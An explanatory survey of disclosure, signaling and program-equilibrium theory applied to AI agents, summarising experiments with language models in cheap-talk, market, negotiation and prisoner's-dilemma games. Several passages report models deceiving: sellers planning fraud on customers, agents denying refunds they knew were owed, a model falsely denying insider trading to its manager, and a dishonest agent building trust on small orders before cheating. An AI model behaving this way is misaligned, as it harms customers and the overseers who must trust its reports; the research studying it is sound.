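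Sometimes there is no such type. Suppose a supplier has delivered two batches, one of them faulty, and the manufacturer has time to inspect only one. The supplier knows which batch is faulty and wants the manufacturer to inspect the other. If the manufacturer takes silence to mean that batch A is faulty, suppliers with a faulty batch B will stay silent. If it takes silence to mean that B is faulty, suppliers with a faulty batch A will stay silent. No reading of silence hurts both kinds of supplier, so the supplier has no reason to disclose, even if it has free and perfect proof and the manufacturer knows it does. Their interests are directly opposed on this question, much as in a constant-sum game.

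A sender may also have more than one audience. Strong demand for a product is good news to a firm's investors, but it may attract a new competitor. Smith describes 1990 models of this situation. In one, the firm discloses everything if the competitor is likely to enter anyway, but may withhold information if the competitor's decision depends on what the firm discloses. In another, there are equilibria where the firm reveals moderate news but withholds very good and very bad news.

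### Before and after learning the facts

A supplier may choose to disclose its quality even though it would be better off if no supplier could. Suppose again that the test costs 10. A supplier with a quality of 40 takes the test because it gets 30 by doing so and only 10 by staying silent. But if no supplier could take the test, it would get 50. Every supplier between 20 and 60 is also worse off with the test available, and discloses only because the manufacturer would otherwise assume its quality was low. Suppliers below 20 stay silent and lose too, since they get 10 instead of 50. Only suppliers above 60 gain from having the test available.

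A supplier that doesn't yet know its quality should oppose the test. The manufacturer pays 50 on average, which is what the parts are worth on average, whether or not suppliers disclose. Testing therefore can't raise the average price, but four in five suppliers spend 10 on it.

| Rule | Supplier's average payoff before it knows its quality |
|---|---|
| No supplier may test | 50 |
| Each supplier chooses | 42 |
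| Every supplier must test | 40 |

Smith notes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit to never disclosing. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, went further, concluding that a free market leads to more disclosure than is good for society. But Jovanovic warned that this result seems to depend on special features of the model, in particular that nobody can misrepresent anything.

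In the table, the parts sell with or without testing, so testing only moves money between suppliers. Testing is more attractive in advance if some sales depend on it. In the earlier example with worthless copies, the manufacturer bought nothing from unknown suppliers until a test costing 5 let the honest ones sell at 80. Suppose a trading firm expects half of its batches to be sound and half to be worthless, and can sell a sound batch elsewhere for 60. With the test, it earns 75 on a sound batch after paying for testing, a gain of 15. It doesn't test the worthless batches, so it loses nothing on them. The average gain is 7.50 per batch, so the firm should support the test before it knows what it will be selling.

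Firms may also fail to adopt a disclosure rule that would benefit all of them. Smith discusses a 1993 model by Darrough in which two competitors each have some private information about demand and must decide how much to produce. Neither firm wants to commit on its own to sharing what it knows, because its rival would respond to good news about demand by producing more. But if their products are different enough, each would gain more from the other's information than it would lose by sharing its own, so both would sign an agreement to share. If the firms set prices instead of quantities, each commits to full disclosure without an agreement.

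The principal or developer of an AI agent often decides, before the test results are known, whether the agent will keep its test logs in a form that others can check. The agent decides later, during the negotiation and knowing the results, whether to show the logs. An agent with excellent results may have reason to prove them but no means of doing so, because its principal based the earlier decision on the average result.

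### Costly signals

Some facts are too difficult or expensive to prove directly. Grossman mentions a doctor who knows that he is the best but can't demonstrate it to a patient. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can sometimes take the place of proof if it is easier or less expensive for those who have the quality in question than for those who don't. Taking such an action is called *costly signaling*.

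In a simple version of Spence's example, an able worker is worth 10 to an employer and a less able one is worth nothing. A diploma teaches nothing useful, but getting it costs an able worker 6 in effort and a less able one 12. If employers pay 10 to workers with a diploma and nothing to the rest, an able worker gains 4 by getting one. A less able worker would lose 2, so the diploma is a reliable sign of ability. In general, a signal separates good senders from bad ones if

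- faking it would cost a bad sender more than the sender would gain by passing for a good one, and
- giving it costs a good sender less than the sender gains by being believed.

Signaling can leave even good senders worse off. If half of all workers were able and diplomas didn't exist, employers would pay everyone 5. With diplomas, able workers get only 4 after paying for them, but they can't go without because employers would assume a worker with no diploma is worth nothing.

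A good signal can be inexpensive for honest senders. Suppose 2% of sound parts fail within a year and 60% of worthless copies visibly fail. A supplier would gain 80 by passing off a copy as sound. Refunding the price of 80 for each failure would cost it 48 per copy on average, so it would still make a profit. A penalty of 150 per failure would cost it 90 on average, which is more than it gains, but would cost an honest supplier only 3, less than the 5 that the test cost. The penalty has to be larger if the receiver catches only some of the fakes.

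The supplier must actually pay when parts fail, because a fraudster that intends to disappear can promise any penalty. The manufacturer buying the parts must also be unable to cheat, for example by breaking them to collect the money. Grossman's argument for warranties assumes that buyers can't do this. His argument also works differently from Spence's. If a warranty fully compensates the buyer for a failure, the quality of the goods doesn't matter to the buyer, who can accept the warranty without learning anything about them. If a seller offers less, the buyer should suspect that the goods are bad.

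Bertomeu and colleagues describe an extreme form of signaling in which senders that can't afford proof publicly waste exactly as much money as their goods are worth. The receiver can infer the value from the amount wasted, and no sender gains by wasting a different amount. But this leaves these senders with nothing, so they would be unlikely to choose it if they could avoid it.

AI agents may weaken signals that depend on effort. A detailed, carefully worded offer used to show that a supplier had spent hours on a customer, and a fraudster contacting thousands of firms didn't have time to do that for each one. An agent can now write such an offer for a few cents, even if the sender has no parts to sell.

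The same condition explains why good behavior on small orders is weak evidence of an agent's goals. If a dishonest agent gives up 5 on each of ten small orders to earn the manufacturer's trust, and then gains 500 by cheating on a large one, it comes out 450 ahead. Good behavior on the small orders would be a useful signal only if the manufacturer limited the large order so that cheating on it gained less than the 50 the agent had given up.

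## Do language-model agents lie, disclose and check as the theory predicts?

The supplier in the theory works out how the manufacturer will interpret each message, and lies whenever it would gain from lying. A language model may behave differently, because its developers trained it on human writing and then trained it to be helpful and honest, or because it doesn't notice that it would gain from lying. Researchers have therefore tested language models as senders, receivers and traders in games where the theory makes a definite prediction.

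### Talk that nobody can check

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as senders in the Crawford–Sobel game, where a biased sender can credibly give only a rough range. Each model saw the true state (a number between 0 and 1, like the supplier's capacity), its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote one short message. The study classes GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3 as reasoning models because they work through a problem before answering. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers made 39,569 calls to the models, using five levels of bias, several versions of the prompt and 200 states for each combination.

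They scored each message from 0 to 1 by how much it revealed about the state. A message scored 0 if it gave no information about the state and 1 if it showed which of twenty equal intervals the state was in.

| Bias | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

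The averages leave out Llama, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages. As the theory predicts, the other models revealed less as their bias grew, but they still revealed far more than any equilibrium allows. People also tend to reveal too much in laboratory versions of this game.

The models mostly reported the true state plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12 and a true state of 0.50, a typical message was "0.62". Asking the models to maximize their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

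In theory this kind of exaggeration can't last, because the sender will exaggerate more once the receiver discounts its claims. The models didn't take that further step. Adding the bias once is the best message for a receiver that believes every number, since the receiver then does exactly what the sender wants. The models may have been trying to exploit such a receiver or just naming the action they preferred, so their openness isn't good evidence of honesty.

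The exaggeration gained the models nothing, because the receiver was a statistical procedure that learned from the logged messages how each model's numbers related to the truth and corrected for the difference. Against such a receiver, a sender also does best by being transparent. With a bias of 0.12, a sender that reveals everything has an expected loss of 0.0144, while one that uses only the equilibrium's two vague messages has an expected loss of 0.0496. The experiment therefore doesn't show how these models would behave if being vague lowered their loss.

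### Ability and inclination

A model might reveal too much because it can't work out the vague strategy or because it isn't inclined to use it. To separate these explanations, Hasani Balyani and colleagues reran the game and told each model, as a hint, how many intervals the equilibrium has but not where the boundaries are. For a bias of 0.12, a model that understood the game would say either "between 0 and 0.26" or "between 0.26 and 1".

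The four models without reasoning almost never named a correct interval. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. So the reasoning models could produce the equilibrium strategy with the hint, but none adopted it without the hint. Following the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias, as one would expect with this receiver.

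It is less clear whether the models calculated the intervals or remembered them, since the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. As a control, the researchers specified two intervals too many in the instructions, so no equilibrium was possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, which suggests that it was calculating. GPT-5.5 did this at most 2% of the time and mostly used the false number, sending labels such as "Interval 9".

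The researchers nearly missed the difference between the two groups of models. Their original software took the first number in each message as the sender's report, so it read "Interval 7" as the number 7. When GPT-5.5 divided the range into seven intervals with exactly the right boundaries, the software counted only two. The researchers found the mistake by scoring the text of the messages directly. Other experiments with free-form messages risk similar errors, especially if another language model scores the messages.

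### A market where fraud pays

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studied a game in which, as in car repair, a seller can profit from its customer's ignorance. Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers can tell which. A full treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a basic treatment costs 2 and solves only the small one. A customer who buys a treatment pays the price and gets 10 if it works, while one who stays at home gets 1.6. Four sellers competed for four customers, and GPT-5.1 played all eight.

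Sellers planned to give every customer the basic treatment and charge for the full one, whether they had no instructions about their goals or had been told to maximize their own payoff. In the one-round version of the game, no customers bought from either group. The theory predicts the fraud, but it also predicts that customers would still buy, because competition should push the price of the full treatment down to 3, and at that price a customer who expects to be cheated would still get 2 on average. The GPT-5.1 sellers asked for 7 or 8.

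The researchers also ran a version in which customers could verify which treatment they had received, but not whether it was the right one. In theory, this is enough to make sellers honest. A seller that charges 3 for the basic treatment and 7 for the full one makes a profit of 1 on either, so it has no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers can infer this from the prices, so they should prefer such a seller.

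But the customers didn't reason this way. Sellers told to maximize their own payoff charged 5 and 9 on average, which gave them equal profits on the two treatments, and no customers came. Sellers with no instructions charged 4 and 7. They earned more on the basic treatment and so had a reason to give it to everyone, yet every customer came, even though they could expect to get only 1 on average, less than by staying at home. The customers seem to have responded to the low prices and ignored what those prices implied about the seller's incentives.

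Verification didn't reliably help over 16 rounds either. Prices fell and most customers entered the market, but the fraud continued. When sellers had no instructions and customers couldn't recognize them from one round to the next, total income was 234 if the treatment was unverifiable and 129 if it was verifiable. Letting customers recognize sellers raised customers' income from 103 to 184 when the sellers had no instructions, but lowered it from 160 to 55 when the sellers were told to be selfish. Both verification and reputation helped more consistently in an earlier experiment with people.

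Two changes did work in the one-round game. When a rule forced sellers to solve the customer's problem, every customer came. When the prompt told sellers to care about fairness or the total payoff, fraud almost disappeared.

### When the receiver can check some claims

Most real negotiations mix claims that the receiver can check with claims that it can't. Mahmud and colleagues built a game called MixTalk to study this. The sender might be a job applicant, a patient with an insurance claim or a used-car seller. It knows 12 facts, six of which the receiver can check, or 24 facts with 12 checkable in a larger version. Each claim slightly lowers the sender's payoff, and a claim that a check contradicts lowers it further. The receiver can make only a few checks, each of which lowers its own payoff, and it gains more the better it estimates all the facts.

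Five models played both roles against each other, with 90 games per pairing in each version. The table shows the averages for the smaller version. The receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus what it spent on checks.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
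| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers and vice versa. Kimi and Gemini fit this description, but GPT-5-mini did well in both roles and GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both. With only five models, the pattern is weak.

The receivers were about equally accurate, so their ranking depended almost entirely on how much they spent. GPT-4.1-mini spent more than three times as much as GPT-5-mini and was no more accurate. Receivers in this tournament did poorly because they paid for checks they didn't need, not because they were gullible. Advice can reduce this waste. When the researchers told Grok how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim and suggested a budget, its spending in the larger version of the game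 fell by about 19% and its payoff rose by about 6%.

GPT-4.1-mini was also the only sender that never misstated a fact, checkable or not, although it left out about half of them. It earned 0.47, compared with 0.53 for Kimi, which lied about both kinds. The models differ in other ways, so this gap doesn't measure the value of lying, but honesty didn't ruin GPT-4.1-mini's payoff.

To isolate the effect of verification, the researchers changed the rules for one pairing, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. When they removed all checks and made claims free, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When they let the receiver see the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, Grok almost stopped inventing things but left out more unfavorable facts. The receiver was most accurate with full verification and least accurate with none.

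If receivers assumed the worst about whatever a sender left out, omission would not work and senders would disclose nearly everything. In the larger version of MixTalk, at least three of the five models instead guessed that omitted facts were about average. People make a similar mistake in disclosure experiments. But receivers in MixTalk have some reason not to assume the worst, because senders pay for each claim and may leave out a decent fact to save money.

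### Structured claims and audits

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, an April 2026 study, GPT-4.1 played both a Trader, which proposes financial trades, and a Risk Manager, which approves or rejects them. The interesting cases are trades that barely comply with the risk limits, so the Risk Manager can't tell from the proposal alone whether they are safe. In one condition the Trader sent only the proposal, and in the other it added a short text and up to four claims in a fixed format, such as whether the trade was a hedge or a speculation and whether the risk was within the limit. The Risk Manager audited some of the proposals. The researchers ran 200 episodes for each setting and repeated them five times.

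| Share of proposals audited | Joint payoff with structured claims | Joint payoff without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 1.61 | 0.13 |
| All | 1.54 | −0.07 |

With structured claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of the borderline trades. Without them, it approved about 9% when there were no audits and none when it audited everything. Fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the limits in these runs.

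The rules of the experiment produced much of this apparently strong support for verifiable claims. They required the Risk Manager to reject any unclear proposal that lacked structured claims, unless its reported figures were comfortably within the limits, so leaving the claims out led to rejection almost automatically. Most of the benefit appeared even when the Risk Manager audited nothing, and auditing everything slightly lowered the joint payoff because audits cost money. The study also had no condition in which the Trader explained itself in ordinary text, so it can't show whether the fixed format mattered or whether any extra information would have worked as well.

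The study's test of deterrence has a similar problem. Let *V* be what the Trader gains if a bad trade is approved and *L* what it loses if an audit catches it. Ignoring the small cost of writing the claims, lying pays unless the chance of getting caught is at least

V / (V + L)

In the condition where lying was most tempting, V was 2 and L was 1, so the chance of an audit had to be at least two thirds to deter lying. The Risk Manager audited only 30% of proposals, so the formula predicts that the Trader would lie. Yet only 0.4% of approved trades broke the limits, which fear of audits can't explain. GPT-4.1 may have been reluctant to lie, or the approval rule may have stopped most bad trades. Because audits were so rare, deterrence also probably doesn't explain why checking one random claim per audit worked about as well as checking all four.

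### Promises in repeated games

Cheap talk may also affect what agents do next. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lore and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without telling them when the game would end. In half of the games, each agent could send one sentence before each round and was told that these messages weren't binding. In most combinations of model and setting, the average rate of cooperation changed more smoothly over the ten rounds when the agents could talk.

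The same laboratory extended the experiment to four games and 19,200 pairs of agents in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026). Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five. In all five, the game was described as a social or team situation. Messages also raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and each agent earned between 0.4 and 1.0 more per round.

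This is consistent with the theory that a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is worthless, because that theory is about a single round. When a game continues with no known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium because each agent can punish the other later, and talking may help them settle on it.

The messages may instead have corrected an odd habit. Without messages, 91.5% of the agents run by the model Qwen changed their action after every round. They did so even in a game called Harmony, where switching has no strategic purpose because cooperating is better for each agent whatever the other does. Qwen and Granite, which had the same habit, account for most of the average effect. Switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but only by 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

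Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's latest message with irrelevant text. For Qwen, the real message reduced the expected amount of switching by 12.9 points and the irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, the irrelevant text reduced switching slightly more than the real message did. So at least part of the effect comes from having some text in the prompt rather than from believing a promise. Less switching also doesn't mean that agents keep their word, since an agent that promises to cooperate and defects in every round never switches.

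### Do agents choose to be checked?

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what the agents could verify. There is less evidence on whether agents will adopt a safeguard themselves, particularly if they have to give something up for it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a market of 18 traders, all run by DeepSeek-V3 and told to care only about their own payoff. Each trader produced one good and needed two others, so it had to trade. Either party to a trade could take the other's goods without delivering its own. From round 51 onward, the researchers added traders programmed to cheat, until they made up almost half of the market.

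The traders could always talk. In some markets they could also use one additional safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it costs to use | Average honest trader's total payoff over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out the trade for both sides | Nothing | 1,556 |
| None, only talk | | 1,209 |
| Contract with a penalty of 6 for breaking it | Nothing, if the trader keeps its word | 1,130 |
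| Court that checks complaints against the trading record | 1 per complaint | 852 |
| Private punishment of another trader | 1 for every 3 of damage | 685 |

If both sides hand a trade to the mediator, neither can cheat, and an honest trader gives up nothing by using it. The traders used the mediator for 57.8% of their trades.

The contracts were much less popular than the theory suggests. An agent that intends to deliver has nothing to fear from a penalty and is protected if its partner cheats. But the market with contracts had 2,717 trades, against 12,563 in the market with only talk. Ng and Shen report that traders saw the penalty as a risk to themselves, and that the extra steps gave them more chances to back out. Traders broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite the penalty.

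According to Ng and Shen, private punishment failed because each trader preferred to let others pay for it, while the filing fee and the risk of a fine for an invalid complaint kept traders from using the court. But lack of use can't be the whole explanation, because an unused safeguard should make no difference. The markets with these safeguards both did much worse than the one with only talk, even before the cheats arrived. Each market ran only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

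Agents have been more willing to use contracts in simpler games. In *CoopEval* (2026), models first designed and proposed their own contracts or mediators for games like the prisoner's dilemma. According to the summary in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. A *CoopEval* contract directly changes what each player earns, so the players don't have to arrange delivery and less can go wrong.

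Better reasoning may make agents less willing to pay for enforcement. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents decided how much to contribute to a common pool, and each round they chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to punish one another. Ng and Shen cite contribution rates of 69% to 94% for traditional models and 27% to 63% for reasoning models. *Guardrails Between Agents* notes that the reasoning models often avoided the group with punishment and free-rode on others' contributions. Their behavior is closer to what game theory predicts for selfish players.

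Even when verification helps, the benefit may be too small to justify using it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found a modest gain from automatically checking the structure of messages between negotiating agents. It didn't measure how much delay or computation the check added, so the net benefit is unknown.

Ng and Shen also had language models try to sabotage the mediated market. Honest traders could dismiss false accusations about past trades by checking the public record. The most damaging saboteurs therefore cited real trades and added invented motives, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Traders could verify the trade in the record, but not the motive. This attack cut honest traders' payoffs by 13%, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the attack also flooded the market with fake offers, and a cruder attack happened to raise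 payoffs by 14%.

### Training, instructions and stronger models

A deployed agent may be honest because honesty serves its goals or because its developer trained it to be. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives some evidence on this. It had 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, act as a company's customer-service agent. In the cases that counted, the company owed the customer something, such as a refund. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it knew about the obligation. They then gave it a business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie, and had it talk to a customer agent that could look up the policy.

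With the same incentive, some models rarely lied while others lied in several kinds of business, so the difference must come from the models. An explicit instruction to deceive made most of them lie considerably more. Further training for honesty reduced lying under the business incentive, while further training with rewards that favored the company didn't measurably increase it. This is reassuring only about the rewards tested, because a company could train an agent for longer or with rewards that make lying more profitable.

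Models may also be inclined to conceal things when they gain nothing from it. In an experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model had traded shares on a secret tip, and its manager asked whether it had received inside information. The model's payoff was the same whatever it answered, but its preference for a false denial was stronger when the manager didn't already know the truth, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The size of the effect depended on how the situation was framed. Game theory predicts no such preference in an agent with nothing to gain, but these models showed one, so removing the profit from a lie may not be enough to prevent it.

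None of the experiments tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so it is uncertain how far any of these results apply to them. The reasoning models in the cheap-talk benchmark could construct a strategically vague message that the others couldn't, and reasoning models contributed less to the common pool. Both findings suggest that more capable models could behave more like the theory's selfish sender, but they don't show that the models will, because training can also change what a model is inclined to do.

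The researchers assigned goals through the prompt, which is also how firms instruct their agents. In the market of Erlei and Meub, a single sentence about what the seller should care about determined whether it planned to cheat every customer or cheated almost none. The customers couldn't see that sentence. By verifying the treatment, they could learn what the seller had done, but not which goal it was pursuing.

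## Can an agent prove what it will do?

The customers in Erlei and Meub's market would have known whether to buy if they could have read the sellers' prompts. People can't show others their intentions this way, but an AI agent is a program, and its owner can let others read it. If the program determines what the agent will do later, others can check the agent's promises by reading the program now.

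A plain promise to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma isn't credible, because a firm gets more by defecting whatever the other firm does. As before, the firms get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a firm that defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A commitment to cooperate if and only if the other firm does would solve this. But if both firms make that commitment and act at the same time, each has to know what the other will do before it can decide what to do.

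### Programs that read each other

Suppose each firm submits a program to act for it, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. The firms are then playing a game in which the moves are programs. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither firm could do better by submitting a different one.

In the ordinary dilemma, the manufacturer can switch to defection without affecting what the supplier does, but in the program game, the supplier's program reads whatever the manufacturer submits, so it can react to the switch.

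Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both firms submit it, each gets 3. A firm that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Comparing the texts also avoids circularity, because it doesn't require predicting what the other program will do.

This program, often called CliqueBot, is fragile because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that an added comment is enough to make two such programs defect against each other. Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds in an interview (Filan, 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*) that two programmers might write the same rule differently, one as "if equal,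 cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other as "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The firms could agree on the exact code beforehand, but a supplier's agent and a manufacturer's agent do different jobs, so they will rarely share the same code.

Looser comparisons are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He remembers that the winning program contained such words but still defected.

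### Cooperating on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs whose choices depend on what the other program will do rather than how it is written. One of them, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each has to prove something about a program that is trying to prove something about it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes this apparent problem as an infinite regress. The regress would seem to make both searches for a proof fail and both programs defect. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can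 prove the statement.

Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can prove this conditional from the programs' code. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the statement has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

The theorem avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines the argument in words. Let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ is provable, then both programs cooperate."

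1. Suppose Ψ is provable. The proof system can then also prove that Ψ is provable, by checking the proof. Combining this with Ψ itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. A FairBot that finds a proof of the other's cooperation cooperates. So both cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 have shown that if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ states, so the two steps amount to a proof of Ψ.
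4. Ψ is therefore provable, and by steps 1 and 2 both programs cooperate.

The FairBot of Barasz and colleagues could search for proofs without limit, which no real program can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so the result also holds for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed number of characters, provided the limit is large enough.

A FairBot can't be exploited as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it never cooperates with a program that will defect. This also makes a pair of FairBots an equilibrium. A firm that replaces its FairBot gets at most 3 if the new program provably cooperates, and at most 1 otherwise. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same argument in formal notation.

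Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with programs written in a different style or even a different programming language, but only if the other program's cooperation is easy enough to prove. If a supplier's agent would have cooperated but its code is too tangled to analyse within the limit, FairBot defects and the supplier gets 0. Firms that expect to deal with programs like FairBot therefore have a direct incentive to make their own agents easy to check.

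The simplest way to search for a proof is to try every possible text in alphabetical order, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that if the programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. An agent could therefore send a proof along with its code, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

### Copying a simulation

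A program can also find out what another will do by running it. But two programs that each simulate the other and copy its action would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by making the simulation random. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating the other. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result.

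When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating the other. Every program further up the chain copies that cooperation, so both firms always get 3. Oesterheld compares the program to *tit for tat*, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

How small must ε be? Suppose the manufacturer uses Oesterheld's program and the supplier submits one that always defects. The supplier gets 5 when the manufacturer's program cooperates without looking and 1 when it looks, so on average it gets

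5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is at most 3 if ε is at most 1/2.

The supplier could try something subtler and defect only some of the time. Suppose its program cooperates with probability q and draws a new random number each time it runs. The simulated run and the real run are then independent, so the manufacturer's program may see cooperation while the supplier actually defects. The manufacturer's program cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q, and the supplier's average payoff is

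3qc + 5(1 − q)c + (1 − q)(1 − c) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q²

At q = 1 this equals 3. The curve bends downward, so full cooperation is the supplier's best choice only if the curve has not started to fall before q reaches 1. Its slope there is 1 − 3ε, so ε must be at most 1/3.

The limit is lower because occasional defection can benefit the supplier even when constant defection doesn't. If the supplier defects 1% of the time, it gains 2 in about 1% of real encounters. But 1% of the manufacturer's simulations also produce a defection, which its program copies, and the supplier loses 3 each time. The program runs a simulation only with probability 1 − ε, so the supplier loses on balance if 3(1 − ε) is more than 2. With ε at 0.4, constant defection would earn only 2.6, but defecting one time in six would earn 3.02.

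An ε of at most 1/3 deters more elaborate programs too. Any program the supplier submits receives the same input in the simulation as in the real run, so it cooperates with the same probability in both, and the calculation still applies. This assumes that the program can't tell a simulation from the real run.

A smaller ε is safer but takes more computation, because a chain contains 1/ε programs on average, or three at ε = 1/3 and a hundred at ε = 0.01. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program gets 1 − ε on average, while FairBot gets 1.

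The two approaches can work together. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) considers what happens when one firm relies on proof and the other on simulation. If FairBot found a proof that Oesterheld's program will cooperate, FairBot would cooperate, and so would Oesterheld's program, whether it copied FairBot or cooperated without simulating it. Löb's theorem again implies that the proof exists, so both cooperate.

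### Which outcomes can programs sustain?

Tennenholtz showed that readable programs can stabilise many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. His result, called a *folk theorem* after a family of results on repeated games, holds that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself. An outcome is feasible if the players can reach it by some combination of their actions, including random ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so programs can sustain any feasible pair of payoffs above 1.

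The programs that achieve this work like CliqueBot. Each plays its part in the agreed outcome if the other program is the agreed one, and otherwise limits the other firm to the payoff that firm can guarantee itself. The firms need an outcome that both prefer to no deal, but they don't need to share any final goal. No such outcome exists in a constant-sum game, because the payoffs the players can guarantee themselves already add up to the total.

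Oesterheld's program reaches only some of these outcomes in games with other payoffs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that programs can reach more of them by simulating one another using a shared source of random numbers.

The theorem doesn't settle which outcome the firms will choose. Suppose the manufacturer submits a program under which the supplier must always cooperate while the manufacturer cooperates only half the time. The supplier would get 1.5 and the manufacturer 4. The supplier would get only 1 by defecting, so accepting is an equilibrium too. The supplier would prefer an arrangement that gives both firms 3, or one that reverses the roles. If each firm submits a program that enforces the arrangement it likes best, the programs don't match and both get 1. It also remains an equilibrium for both firms to submit programs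 that always defect. The firms must still bargain, but over programs instead of prices, even if they end up building one successor agent to act for both.

Competition may favour cooperative programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies eight programs, including ones that always cooperate or always defect, and finds equilibria with full cooperation, partial cooperation and none. It also simulates populations in which the more successful programs spread, and every simulated population ended in full cooperation. But none of the eight programs demanded an unequal split, so the result doesn't show what firms would agree on if each preferred a different agreement.

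### Programs that surprise their designers

It is hard to predict what programs that reason about each other will do. Critch and colleagues studied CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. It seems more generous than FairBot, and it never exploits anyone, because it defects only against programs that will also defect. Yet two CUPODs with a large enough search limit defect against each other. If there were a proof that both defect, both would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

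Critch and colleagues presented the FairBot case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% wrongly guessed that two copies would defect. A firm that gives unknown agents the benefit of the doubt could make the opposite mistake. It could expect to cooperate with a similar firm, only for cooperation to collapse once each can read the other's program.

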